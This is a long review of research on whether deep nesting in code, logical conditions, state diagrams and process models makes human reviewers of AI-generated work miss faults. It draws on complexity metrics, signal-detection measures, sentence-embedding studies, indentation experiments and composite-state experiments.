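# Nesting depth and human error detection in AI-generated code and plans

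## What nesting depth is and what a reviewer has to do

Nesting means placing one structure inside another, such as a condition inside a loop, a box inside a box in a diagram, or a subtask inside a task. Nesting depth is the number of structures that enclose a given element. Programmers have long suspected that deep nesting makes code hard to follow, and Harrison and Magel (1981) proposed a numerical measure of complexity based on nesting in *A Complexity Measure Based On Nesting Level*.

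AI systems now write a great deal of code and draw up plans that they then carry out. The people who oversee them are supposed to catch the mistakes. Limiting nesting depth would be an easy way to help these people if deep nesting makes them miss faults, but it would achieve much less if deep nesting only makes reading slower or less pleasant.

### Depth in code, logic, diagrams and plans

Control flow is the order in which a program's instructions run. An `if` encloses lines that run only when its condition holds, and a loop encloses lines that it repeats. The nesting depth of a line is the number of these control-flow structures around it.

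Researchers usually want one figure for a whole function. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026), a study of how well language models understand code, uses the deepest level in the function and counts loops, conditionals and exception-handling blocks (code for dealing with errors). Tools count levels differently. In Micro Focus' *Absolute Complexity*, the documentation of a code-analysis tool, a conditional that isn't inside another conditional has level 1. SonarSource, which makes code checkers, starts at 0. The clang-tidy check for C++ code, *readability-function-cognitive-complexity*, also adds a level for a class inside a function. The same code can therefore have a depth of 4 in one paper and 3 in another.

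Logical expressions also have depth, though no indentation shows it. In `signed_in and (on_team or (admin and not locked))`, two pairs of brackets enclose `locked`, so its depth is two. GNU's *Complexity Measurement Algorithm* combines both kinds of depth. It scores the operators inside the brackets, with a higher score for some mixtures of operators. It then multiplies the score by a factor for each layer of code around the expression, so the same condition counts for more when it is deeper in a function.

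A state diagram shows the situations a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A composite state contains other states. For example, "signed in" might contain "editing", which might contain "unsaved changes". A process model charts the steps of a procedure, and a sub-process is a group of those steps folded into one box and shown separately. A box marked "check access" could hide four steps, whereas indented code shows every level on the page at once.

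Plans nest tasks inside other tasks. An AI agent moving a company's documents to a new server might list "migrate permissions", under that "copy the access rules", and under that "try the rules on ten accounts", which puts the last step inside two other tasks. The outer task is usually the purpose of the inner steps, so the reviewer has to check whether those steps would accomplish it. Because an outer condition in code instead determines whether the inner line runs, a result about nested conditions may not apply to plans, even at equal depth.

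### One access check, written twice

Take a rule with four conditions. A user may open a document if the user has signed in, the account is active, the user belongs to the document's team, and nobody has locked the document. Here is the rule as four nested ifs, with two complexity scores counted line by line:

```
def may_open(user, doc):               # cyclomatic +1
    if user.signed_in:                 # cyclomatic +1   cognitive +1
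        if user.active:                # cyclomatic +1   cognitive +2
            if user.team == doc.team:  # cyclomatic +1   cognitive +3
                if not doc.locked:     # cyclomatic +1   cognitive +4
                    return True
    return False

# total: 5        total: 10
```

And here it is as flat code, with four early returns. A `return` ends the function at once and hands back the answer.

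```
def may_open(user, doc):               # cyclomatic +1
    if not user.signed_in:             # cyclomatic +1   cognitive +1
        return False
    if not user.active:                # cyclomatic +1   cognitive +1
        return False
    if user.team != doc.team:          # cyclomatic +1   cognitive +1
        return False
    if doc.locked:                     # cyclomatic +1   cognitive +1
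        return False
    return True

# total: 5        total: 4
```

The two versions give the same answer for every user and document. Both reach `return True` only when all four conditions hold, but only the nested version encloses that line in them.

Cyclomatic complexity comes from McCabe (1976), who wanted to find modules that would be hard to test or maintain. McCabe drew a program as a graph, with blocks of code as nodes and the possible moves between them as edges. The score is

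v = e − n + 2p

where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate routines, here one. Give the access check a node for each condition, a node for each `return`, and a shared exit. The nested version has 10 edges and 7 nodes, the flat version 13 edges and 10 nodes, and both come to 5. There is a shortcut that avoids the graph: count the conditions and add one. The result is the number of independent paths through the code, which is handy for a tester. Five tests cover the access check, one for each way of being refused and one for success.

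Nesting does not affect this score, by design. McCabe counted `if A and B` as two conditions because it is equivalent to an `if B` inside an `if A`.

In *Cognitive Complexity*, a white paper for SonarSource, Campbell (2021) proposed a score that does increase with nesting. Each break in the linear flow of the code, such as an `if` or a loop, adds one, and a nested break adds one more for every level around it. The second `if` in the nested access check therefore adds two, the third three and the fourth four. In the flat version, every `if` is at the top level and adds one. The early returns add nothing, because Campbell thinks they often make code clearer. With n conditions, the nested version scores n(n+1)/2 and the flat version n, so eight conditions would give 36 against 8.

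Small differences in style also change the score. An `else` adds one regardless of depth, on the reasoning that the reader has already done the work at the `if`. Adding an `else` to each of the four nested ifs, for example to give a different refusal message, raises the total from 10 to 14. Joining all four conditions with `and` in a single `if` lowers Cognitive Complexity to 2, one for the `if` and one for the run of identical operators, while cyclomatic complexity stays at 5.

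There are two reasons to be careful with the scores of 10 and 4. First, the extra points for nesting rest on an assumption. Campbell calls it "intuitively obvious" that five structures in a row are easier to understand than the same five nested. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) tested whether the score predicts how people perform and found mixed results for correct answers. Second, the score is a total, not a measure of depth. Ten ifs in a row score 10, the same as the nested access check, so a study that finds trouble with high-scoring code has not shown that depth is the cause.

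Psychologists would explain any difficulty that nesting causes in terms of working memory, the limited capacity for holding and combining information over a few seconds. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, separates two sources of that demand. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, mainly from how many parts a person must consider together, and it shrinks as the person learns the subject. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. Both versions of the access check contain the same four conditions, so any extra difficulty in one of them should be extraneous. In real code, deeply nested functions often do complicated things, so comparing them with shallow functions usually mixes the two kinds of load.

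### Five things a reader can do with code

Experimenters have to give their participants something to do, and what they choose varies a lot. These are the main tasks, with the access check as the material:

| Task | Example | What success takes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | An inactive user tries to open an unlocked document. True or False? | Following the code for one case |
| Answer a question about behaviour | Can anyone ever open a locked document? | Knowing what the code does across cases |
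| Rate readability | How easy is this code to read, from 1 to 5? | Nothing; it is an opinion |
| Judge correctness | Does this code enforce the company's rule? | Knowing both the code and the rule |
| Locate a fault | Which line is wrong? | Tying the problem to a place in the code |

These five measures don't all measure the same thing. Feitelson, in *Considerations and Pitfalls for Reducing Threats to the Validity of Controlled Experiments*, points out that a person can work out what a program prints by stepping through it one instruction at a time, without knowing what the program is for. But when a loop repeats many times, its purpose can be easier to see than its steps are to trace.

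There is some evidence that the link between nesting and comprehension depends on the reader's task. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an analysis by Kasto and colleagues of a first-year Java exam. The depth of nested blocks correlated with how well students traced code to its output, but the analysis found no significant correlation for questions that asked them to explain code in plain English. The exam programs were very short, so this is weak evidence about large systems.

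Feitelson objects to using ratings as measurements at all, because they mix a person's notion of what understanding is with that person's mistakes about how hard the code is. For example, someone can find the flat access check pleasant to read and still misunderstand it.

A reviewer can understand what code does without noticing that it does the wrong thing, and this gap matters most for oversight. If the flat version lacked its two lines about `user.active`, a careful reader could still predict the output for any user and would correctly say that inactive users get in. But only someone who had the company's rule in mind would notice that a condition was missing. Feitelson recommends distinguishing such errors of omission from errors of commission, where the mistake is visible in the code. Some faults can be found with a quick scan and hardly any understanding of the code.

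A reviewer's attention also affects which defects they find. In *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment on code review, 106 participants looked for two defects in different files. They found one, a mishandled corner case, more often when its file came first (p = 0.011). The result for the other, a missing `break` statement, was inconclusive. File order does not change how hard any line is to understand, so comprehension alone can't explain the result for the corner case.

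Even "find the bug" can mean different tasks. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025), a study of novice programmers, told participants that the code contained exactly one bug, in one statement, and that they only had to locate it. A reviewer isn't told how many bugs there are, so they also have to decide whether there is anything to find and when to stop looking.

Showing that people understand flat code better doesn't establish that they catch more faults in it. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022), a survey of the field's methods, found no study in its sample of how understanding code affects anything else. It also criticises experiments that use bug fixing to measure comprehension, because bug fixing involves much more than comprehension.

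### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that deals with picking out a signal from noise. For a code reviewer the signal is a fault. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and passing over one is a miss. Reporting a fault in sound code is a false alarm. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) gives the standard formulas, which for code review become:

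hit rate = hits ÷ number of faulty items

false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ number of sound items

Suppose two people review the same 100 access checks, of which 20 are faulty. The lenient reviewer flags 10 of the faulty checks and 8 of the sound ones, for a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The strict reviewer flags 18 of the faulty checks and 40 of the sound ones, for rates of 90% and 50%. The strict reviewer has found almost twice as many faults, but is that person better at telling good code from bad?

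By the usual measure, sensitivity, the two reviewers are equally good at telling faulty work from sound work. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. It is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 for the lenient reviewer and 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 for the strict one. The strict reviewer needs less evidence before reporting a fault, a threshold psychologists call the criterion. A low criterion may be the right choice when a missed fault would be a disaster, but more than two thirds of the strict reviewer's reports are wrong, and colleagues may stop reading them.

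Results from real programmers look worse than either of these. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a statement of what should be true at some point in a program. The programmers were right on 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If each judgment was yes or no, their hit rate was 49% and their false alarm rate was 26%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.6, where random guessing would score zero.

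Reviewers have to find evidence before they can weigh it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible from whether the overseer can notice them. Nesting could interfere with either. In the nested access check, every cue is on the page, but the reader may fail to notice some of them. In a process model with a folded sub-process, the reader may never open the sub-process and so never see the cues inside it.

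Nesting could also change the criterion without changing sensitivity. Reviewers might distrust code that looks convoluted and flag more of it as faulty, which would raise both hits and false alarms. If every sample in an experiment contained a fault, deep nesting would then appear to improve detection. Or reviewers might tire of deeply nested code and approve it more readily, and the same experiment would make them look worse at detecting faults when they had only become more lenient. To distinguish these shifts from changes in sensitivity, an experiment has to include sound code as well as faulty code at each depth and count the false alarms.

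## Two explanations of why deep nesting should be hard to read

One explanation is that each level of nesting gives the reader something more to keep in mind, and people can only keep a few things in mind at once. The rival explanation is that the difficulty comes from features that often accompany depth, not from depth itself. Deeply nested functions tend to be long, contain many conditions and spread across the screen, and these features may be what slows readers down and leads them to make mistakes.

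The two explanations lead to different advice. If memory is the problem, flattening a function should help its reviewers even if it keeps every condition. If memory isn't the problem, flattening would help little, and it would be better to shorten the function or lay it out more clearly.

### What the reader has to hold at each line

In the nested access check, a reader who arrives at `return True` needs all four conditions to say when that line runs. The load gets heavier if each `if` has an `else` with its own refusal message. Here the comments show what is true at each `return`, and how many `else` branches are still to come:

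```
def check(user, doc):
    if user.signed_in:
        if user.active:
            if user.team == doc.team:
                if not doc.locked:
                    return "open"             # 4 passed            4 to come
                else:
                    return "document locked"  # 3 passed, 1 failed  3 to come
            else:
                return "wrong team"           # 2 passed, 1 failed  2 to come
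        else:
            return "account inactive"         # 1 passed, 1 failed  1 to come
    else:
        return "not signed in"                # 1 failed            0 to come
```

The `else` branches come in the opposite order to the `if`s, so the first `else` belongs to the last `if`, and the last `else` belongs to an `if` eleven lines above it. Closing braces in a language like Java pose the same matching problem. In a flat version, each message would come directly under its own condition, so the reader could finish with one condition before reading the next.

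This difference is easy to overstate. The last line of the flat access check also runs only when all four conditions hold, and a reader of either version could summarize those conditions as "nothing wrong so far". So the memory explanation is more convincing as a claim about ifs whose `else` hasn't appeared yet than as a claim about how many facts are true at a line.

The reader's task should matter too. In *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers* (1977), Green gave programmers two tasks: tracing a program's execution, and working out which conditions must hold for it to reach a given point. Someone tracing a single user through the access check can forget each condition after following the correct branch, but someone working out when a line runs has to keep track of every condition around it. A reviewer asking when a script could delete a folder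 is doing the second task, so memory should matter more to that reviewer than to a person predicting output.

### Clauses inside clauses

Much of the support for the memory explanation comes from research on sentences. *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure* (Larkin and Burns, 1977) gives this example: "The wall that the tapestry that the curator viewed covered crumbled." The sentence is grammatical and means that the curator viewed the tapestry, the tapestry covered the wall, and the wall crumbled. But the reader has to remember three nouns and then pair them with three verbs in reverse order, which is also how the `else` branches pair with the `if`s. Linguists call this structure centre-embedding, because each inner clause is in the middle of another.

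Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, argued on theoretical grounds that memory sets the limit. They imagined a device that stores all the rules of a grammar but has limited working space, much as a person can know the rules of arithmetic and still be unable to do long sums in their head. The device can process embedding only up to some depth, but more space lets it go deeper without new rules. They also pointed out that languages offer ways around the problem. For example, English speakers can turn "if, whenever X then Y, then Z" into "Z if whenever X, then Y", which puts less strain on memory.

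*Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?*, a paper on how people learn embedded structures, gives the example of a dog "on the sidewalk near the tree by the house", where each new phrase goes on the end. A programmer does something similar by replacing nested ifs with early returns. Adding phrases to the end makes English sentences slightly harder to understand, and centre-embedding makes them harder still.

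Larkin and Burns tested whether memory alone, without any grammar, could cause the difficulty. They played lists of four to ten items to students and asked them to pair the first item with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Some students heard digits, some heard letters followed by digits, and some heard nouns followed by verbs. Others heard embedded sentences and had to break them up into simple ones.

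Performance fell with length in every group. With digits, the share of recalled items that students paired correctly was 95% for two pairs, then 84%, 72% and 57% for three, four and five. With sentences, it fell from 87% to 55% and then stayed just above 50%. By then the students were close to guessing, which would produce about one correct pair at any length. They mostly forgot the order of the items rather than the items themselves. Random digits have no grammar to misunderstand, so the digit results are decent evidence that matching items in reverse order is itself hard.

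The students also did better with the outermost pair and the innermost pair (the two neighbours in the middle of the list) than with the pairs in between. If code works the same way, people reading the access check should confuse "wrong team" and "account inactive" more often than the other two refusals.

It is unclear whether there is a depth at which people suddenly fail. Larkin and Burns report that Miller and Isard found in 1964 that memory dropped sharply once a sentence had more than one embedded clause. Larkin and Burns's own digit results declined steadily. Their sentence results dropped sharply at two embeddings, but the difference between the groups' rates of decline wasn't statistically significant.

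In a newer theory, Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022) propose that readers forget parts of a sentence and fill the gaps with the usual wording (*A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*). Someone who has read "the report that the doctor annoyed the patient" may forget the word "that" and reconstruct "the report by the doctor annoyed the patient". This is already a complete sentence, so the next verb is a surprise. The difficulty therefore appears just after the embedded clause ends.

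Hahn and colleagues tested this on 100 English speakers. Readers took about 217 milliseconds longer on the final verb when the sentence had three noun-verb pairs instead of two. They were about 166 milliseconds faster when a sentence with an embedded clause began with "the fact" instead of "the report", which offset most of the delay from an extra level of nesting. A clause starting with "that" follows "fact" about 70% of the time and "report" less than 1% of the time, so readers who saw "fact" were less likely to reconstruct the wrong sentence.

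This is the most worrying version of the memory explanation for someone checking code. A reader who knows they have forgotten a condition can look it up, but one who misremembers it would have no reason to look back. For example, if the outermost condition is `if not user.active`, the reader might remember it twenty lines later as the more usual `if user.active`.

### Code stays on the page

Larkin and Burns played their material through headphones, and participants in Hahn and colleagues' experiment read one word at a time, but a programmer can look at the whole function for as long as they like. Miller and Chomsky allowed for this difference. They said that "(unaided)" speakers should fail to understand deep nesting, and they expected memory aids to extend what people could understand.

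In *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids NICHD*, Craun and Freedle (1969) gave some readers specially structured embedded sentences as a guide to more complex ones. Many of these readers then worked out perfectly who did what to whom, while readers without the guide scored close to the minimum. So embedded sentences may be hard partly because people don't recognise the structure. This may be less of a problem with nested ifs, because programmers see them all the time and know what to expect.

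Indentation helps even more. A reader who meets an `else` doesn't have to remember which `if` it belongs to, because they can look up to the `if` with the same indentation. This spares them much of the matching that Larkin and Burns's students had to do in their heads.

I would not expect the memory problem to disappear, and neither should a manager who has bought everyone bigger monitors.

Looking back takes time, and a long block can push its `if` off the screen. Even when every condition is visible, the reader still has to combine them. So for code, the memory explanation mainly predicts slower reading, plus some errors when the reader forgets a condition without noticing.

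The limits for sentences are also far too strict to apply to code. People struggle with a sentence that has two embedded clauses, but programmers routinely read an `if` inside an `if` inside a loop.

### Where the rule of three or four levels comes from

Programmers often hear that code shouldn't be nested more than three or four levels deep. O'Reilly's *Taming Dangerously Deep Nesting*, an extract from the programming handbook *Code Complete*, supports this rule with studies by Noam Chomsky and Gerald Weinberg, which it says found that few people can understand more than three levels of nested ifs. But the passage cites a 1986 book by Yourdon rather than any work by Chomsky or Weinberg.

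The obvious candidate for Chomsky's part is his 1963 chapter with Miller, which makes a theoretical argument about nesting in English sentences, not ifs. Miller and Chomsky put the limit at "beyond a certain point", not at three levels. Weinberg's part may come from *IF-THEN-ELSE considered harmful* (Weinberg, Geller and Plum, 1975), but this is a guess, because the passage in *Code Complete* doesn't mention that paper.

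The claim has become stronger as it has been repeated. *Code Complete* says the studies "suggest" a limit. IfSQ's *Managing the Structured Techniques*, a page about Yourdon's book that supports a coding standard, says they have "shown" it, and leaves out Chomsky and Weinberg. The four-level version has a different origin. IfSQ's *More than 4 levels of nesting too difficult* lists it as a research finding, but the finding is that many researchers recommend stopping at four. One of the two sources is Marca's *Some Pascal Style Guidelines*. A style guide's recommendation may be sensible, but it doesn't measure what readers can understand.

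Three or four levels of nesting may be a reasonable place to stop, but it isn't a known limit of the human mind. Schuler, AbdelRahman and colleagues wrote in 2010 that short-term memory may hold as few as three or four distinct elements, but an element doesn't have to be a level of nesting. Their model of sentence processing works within that limit by reorganising the sentence, and a programmer might similarly merge "signed in" and "active" into "valid user" and hold one element instead of two. People also differ in how much they can hold.

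### More conditions, more lines, worse layout

The rival explanation is that deeply nested code is hard to read because of other features that tend to come with depth. A function with six levels of nesting has at least six control structures, and it is probably longer than a function with two levels. In 2010, Buse and Weimer built a model of readability from 120 people's ratings and found that more indentation went with lower ratings. Indentation follows nesting in tidy code, so this result is consistent with depth making code harder to read, but the ratings can't separate the effect of depth from the effects of those other features.

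Layout matters because it determines how much of the code a person has to read. In *Indentation in Source Code* (2023), Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues gave 10 students and 10 professional developers short Java programs made of if and print statements, and timed how long each person took to say correctly what a program printed. The average was 48 seconds with indentation and 134 seconds without it, or 179% more.

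The unindented programs took about 145 seconds regardless of structure. The indented ones took 60 seconds when readers had to check every statement, but only 39 seconds when the outer conditions were false and readers could skip what was inside. Indentation seems to help partly by showing people where to jump. The evidence was incomplete, though, because readers did about as well on programs that allowed some skipping as on programs that allowed a lot.

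Braces made no significant difference to the times, even though participants rated code with braces as less demanding, which fits Feitelson's objection to ratings.

### A model of skipping

A follow-up in 2024 turned the idea into a formal model. Its programs contain only ifs, `else` branches and `return` statements, and the model counts the items a person has to read on the way to the answer:

- A `return` counts as 1.
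- A true condition counts as 1, plus whatever the reader finds inside its block.
- A false condition counts as 2, one for the `if` and one for its `else`, plus whatever is in the `else` block.
- Without indentation, a false condition counts for 2 more for every `if` inside the block that the reader could otherwise have skipped.

The last rule is there because someone reading unindented code has to go through a block to find out where it ends. If R is the count for indented code and R′ the count for unindented code, then for a false condition with block A and `else` block B:

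R = 2 + R(B)

R′ = 2 + R′(B) + 2k

where k is the number of ifs inside A. Applied to the access check with refusal messages, written in a language where indentation is optional, the model gives these counts:

| Why the check stops | Indented | Unindented | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not signed in | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Account inactive | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong team | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Document locked | 6 | 6 | 0 |
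| Nothing wrong, document opens | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When the code is indented, readers can work out what happens to a user who hasn't signed in faster than any other case, because they can jump from the first `if` to the last `else`. This case takes the longest to work out without indentation. So nesting can save work, as long as the reader can see where each block ends.

The model doesn't account for memory, so an `if` counts the same at the seventh level as at the first. It also doesn't cover `if`s that follow one another, so it can't predict whether the nested access check is harder than the flat one.

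To test the model, the researchers generated 29-line programs with seven `if` statements each and gave 90 of them to each of 27 people (undergraduates, PhD students and professionals), who had to say which digit each program returned. People took 2.13 times as long without indentation. The ratio was 1.75 for programs where the model predicted no difference, 2.10 for those with one `if` to skip, and 2.45 for those with two.

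The gap grew with the amount of skippable code, as predicted, but there was still a gap when there was nothing to skip, which was not predicted. The researchers could remove this discrepancy by also counting the `return` statements that people skip, but they made that change after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. All 27 people were slower without indentation, but only 13 had a gap that grew significantly with the amount of skippable code.

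Errors rose as well, from 3% of answers with indentation to 17% without. Either explanation could account for this result. On the rival view, bad layout made people read more and lose their way. On the memory view, people without indentation had to match each `else` with its `if` in their heads, much like Larkin and Burns's students.

The 3% is more informative because these programs had seven ifs, and people still made few mistakes when the code was indented. However, every condition was just the word `true` or `false`, so readers had nothing to remember about it once they moved on. The experiment shows that people can find their way through nested blocks, but not that they can keep track of four real conditions while doing so.

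### Whether to indent, and how far

*Indentation* (Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues, 2019) seems at first to contradict this. It compared indentation of zero, two, four and eight spaces and found no significant effect on correct answers, time, perceived difficulty or eye movements. The 22 people in the analysis worked out the output of four Java programs. They were right 73% of the time with no indentation, 68% with two spaces, 77% with four and 55% with eight.

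Two spaces of indentation are enough to show which `else` lines up with which `if`. Wider indentation adds no information, so there is little reason to expect a large benefit from it.

Bauer and colleagues did include code with no indentation at all, so their experiment is also a small test of whether the presence of indentation matters. But their programs were 17 lines long, with only two block structures. People spent around a minute and a half on each, mostly tracking changing values in loops, so there was little code to skip. The experiment was also too small to rule much out, since the researchers estimated that detecting a small effect would have taken about 304 participants. They suggest that indentation might matter more with four or five nested loops.

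Older experiments were just as mixed. Morzeck and colleagues count 12 before their own, most of which found no effect. They suspect that many of those experiments used programs, such as sorting algorithms, whose difficulty masked any benefit from the layout.

Two of the 12 are especially relevant to oversight because participants had to find faults. In 1976 Shneiderman and McKay asked participants to locate and repair bugs in a Pascal program, and indentation had no significant effect. In 2010 Albayrak and Davenport gave 88 first-year students about 100 lines of Java with six functional defects. Students whose code had faulty indentation found 25% fewer defects. The effect was statistically small, and Morzeck and colleagues complain that the report describes neither the code nor the defects. This is weak evidence that a large difference in reading time means a large difference in faults found.

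### How many errors to expect without any effect of depth

People will make more mistakes on code with more conditions even if nesting is harmless. Suppose a reader misreads each condition with probability p, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The chance of misreading at least one of n conditions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 3%, the chance of at least one error is 5.9% for two conditions and 14.1% for five, whether the conditions are nested or in a row. So if a researcher compared two levels of nesting with five and saw errors more than double, the number of conditions alone could explain the increase.

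If the memory explanation is right, p should rise with depth. If p is 3% for the outermost condition and rises by one percentage point with each level, reaching 7% at the fifth, the chance of at least one mistake is 22.7% instead of 14.1%. Only the part above 14.1% would be due to nesting.

These figures are for illustration, and real answers will be messier. A misread condition doesn't always produce a wrong answer. For example, if a user hasn't signed in, misreading the team check won't change the refusal. Readers who skip a block also can't misread the conditions inside it. An experiment can avoid most of these problems by using the same conditions and test cases in the nested and flat versions.

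| What to compare | If memory sets the difficulty | If length, layout and number of conditions set it |
|---|---|---|
| Nested and flat code with the same conditions and similar length | More errors in the nested code | About the same number of errors |
| Tracing one case, and saying when a line runs | Depth does more harm when saying when a line runs | Depth adds no harm of its own to either task |
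| Where errors occur in nested code | Mostly at `else` branches and the ends of blocks, especially at middle levels | Spread across the conditions that people read |
| Keeping the enclosing conditions in view | Helps more as depth increases | Helps about equally at any depth |

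## When hierarchy helps: evidence from state diagrams and process models

Readers of indented code can skip a block they don't need, so nesting sometimes saves them work. Diagrams can hide the block entirely, so a reader who only cares about what happens after a collapsed "check access" box doesn't have to see the steps inside it. On this third view, nesting makes a large design small enough to check, and a reviewer would do worse with a flat version.

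Most of the evidence comes from experiments on state diagrams and process models. Whether hierarchy helped seems to have depended heavily on what the experimenters asked.

### What a folded box gives and what it costs

*Investigating expressiveness and understandability of hierarchy in declarative business process models* (Zugal, Soffer and colleagues, 2013) describes two opposing effects of hierarchy. Abstraction helps by hiding detail, so the reader has less to look at and can see from the boxes how the whole process divides up. Fragmentation makes a model harder to understand when an answer depends on several boxes, because the reader has to move between them and combine the information.

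One of their examples is a process for software developers. It includes test-driven development (TDD), which means writing a test before writing the code that has to pass it. The model lists rules about the steps instead of drawing a path through them. Here is a simplified part of it, with indentation standing in for the boxes:

```
Apply TDD                        (must come before the next box)
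    Write test                   at least once
    Run tests                    straight after each "Write test"
    Write code                   optional
Work with production software
    Merge fix
```

Suppose a reader wants to know whether developers have to run the tests after writing a new one. The rule is inside "Apply TDD", so the reader can open that box and ignore both the other box and the order of the two. In a flat model, this rule would be mixed in with all the others, and the reader would have to work out which ones to ignore.

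Now suppose the reader wants to know whether someone must write code before merging a fix. This takes information from three places:

- The second box contains "Merge fix".
- The top level puts "Apply TDD" before that box.
- The first box makes "Write code" optional.

One participant, thinking aloud, found that "Apply TDD" had to come first and concluded that "Write code" also had to come first. This participant answered 29 of 32 questions correctly, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the mistake.

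The size of the design should also matter. A small diagram has little detail worth hiding, but putting part of it in a box still splits it up. Hierarchy should therefore work best in large designs when the answer is in one place, and worst in small designs when the answer is spread around.

### Composite states made some readers faster

The longest series of experiments is about composite states, which are states in a state diagram that contain other states. The diagrams are drawn in UML, a standard notation for software designs.

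In *Evaluating the Effect of Composite States* (2005), Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues gave 55 fourth-year computer science students two state diagrams, one of a cash machine and one of a phone call. Only one of each student's diagrams had composite states. The students answered six questions about each diagram, such as which state the system would reach after a given series of events.

The students gave 58% more correct answers per unit of time when the diagram had composite states. But the result reversed in a replication, where 178 second-year students with hardly any experience of composite states gave 17% fewer. The researchers concluded that composite states help people who are used to them.

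One weakness of the replication is that the researchers excluded 18 results for diagrams with composite states as extreme or atypical, but only 5 for diagrams without them. A larger problem is that the measure is correct answers per unit of time, which can rise because people answer more accurately or because they answer faster, and these are very different improvements for oversight.

The researchers later looked at accuracy alone. Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states*, report the share of questions that people answered correctly in these two experiments and three later ones:

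| Readers | Diagram | With composite states | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 fourth-year students | Cash machine | 95% | 97% |
| | Phone call | 93% | 95% |
| 178 second-year students | Cash machine | 97% | 96% |
| | Phone call | 90% | 95% |
| 14 PhD students | Cash machine | 68% | 80% |
| | Alarm clock | 79% | 87% |
| 13 undergraduates | Cash machine | 91% | 92% |
| | Alarm clock | 95% | 87% |
| 24 professionals | Digital watch | 75% | 64% |

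The fourth-year students were slightly less accurate with composite states, so their whole advantage must have come from speed. The first two experiments were too easy to reveal much about accuracy, since most people got nearly everything right. The researchers gave the PhD students and the undergraduates harder questions, but those groups were very small and the differences weren't statistically significant.

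### Professionals and the digital watch

The experiment with professionals also tested what people remembered. In *Using Practitioners for Assessing the Understandability of UML Statechart Diagrams*, Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2007) recruited 24 people at a software company. They used a preliminary test to form two groups of similar ability, then gave one group a digital watch diagram with composite states and the other group the same design without them.

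Participants had 25 minutes to answer ten questions with the diagram in front of them. The group with composite states got 75% correct, compared with 64% for the group without them, but a gap this size could easily be chance in such a small experiment (p = 0.092).

The researchers then took the diagrams away and asked participants to fill ten gaps in a description of the watch. The group with composite states did worse, getting 78% correct against the other group's 89% (p = 0.002). It did better on six harder tasks that required participants to apply what they had learned, scoring 37% against 26%, but again the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.179). The researchers concluded that composite states "do not seem to be highly useful" for understanding these diagrams.

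The poorer recall could cause a reviewer to miss contradictions between parts of a design, since they will notice that one part contradicts an earlier one only if they remember the earlier part or go back to it.

The 2007 significance results for this experiment are more reliable than those in the 2009 paper, which gives the same averages but reports all three differences as highly significant. For the ten questions, the averages and standard deviations in the 2009 paper give a t-value of about 1.76, which matches the non-significant result from 2007. The 2009 paper's combined analysis also lists that result as non-significant.

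### Putting the five experiments together

Cruz-Lemus and colleagues combined the results using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. When people answered questions with the diagram in view, they did about a third of a standard deviation worse with composite states (g = −0.33). Neither of the tests taken without the diagram showed a significant overall effect.

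The combined effect of −0.33 is probably too large. For the fourth-year students' scores on the cash machine, the paper gives standard deviations of less than one percentage point. This is impossible because, with six questions, one mistake lowers a student's score by 17 points, so averages of 95% and 97% imply standard deviations of at least six points. The error turned a two-point difference into nearly three standard deviations. With realistic standard deviations, the combined effect shrinks to about −0.2.

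The remaining effect is a small loss of accuracy, mostly among students, on diagrams of 10 to 25 states. The researchers suspect that composite states would be more useful in larger diagrams and to more experienced readers. The digital watch result fits this idea, but that experiment changed the readers, the diagram and the tasks at once, so it can't show which change mattered.

Only one study in this series varied depth itself. In an experiment and a replication from 2005, students answered questions about the same system drawn with no composite states, with one level of them, or with composite states nested inside others. The 2009 paper mentions 38 students and says the flat diagram was easiest to understand. But when the researchers first published the study, they called the results inconclusive and said they had not found a best depth.

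### How far apart two steps are

A process model can nest blocks without hiding their contents. Readers then get no benefit from collapsed blocks, but they still have to work out how the blocks fit together.

Figl and Laue (2011), in *Cognitive Complexity in Business Process Modeling*, tested 199 business students on four models of this kind, each with 21 activities. Every question asked how two activities were related, such as whether they could run at the same time or whether one had to finish before the other began.

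Figl and Laue measured how many levels of nesting separated the two activities. They drew the blocks as a tree and defined the distance as the number of links on the path between the activities, minus one. Two activities in the same block have a distance of 1, no matter how deep that block is. If one activity is two blocks further in than the other, the distance is 3.

Accuracy fell as distance grew (p = 0.042), though not smoothly. Students got 80% of questions right at a distance of 1, 77% at 3 and 65% at 5, but 80% again at 7. Distance had a clearer effect on perceived difficulty, with the average rating rising from 2.9 to about 3.5 on a seven-point scale (p < 0.001). The experiment didn't measure time.

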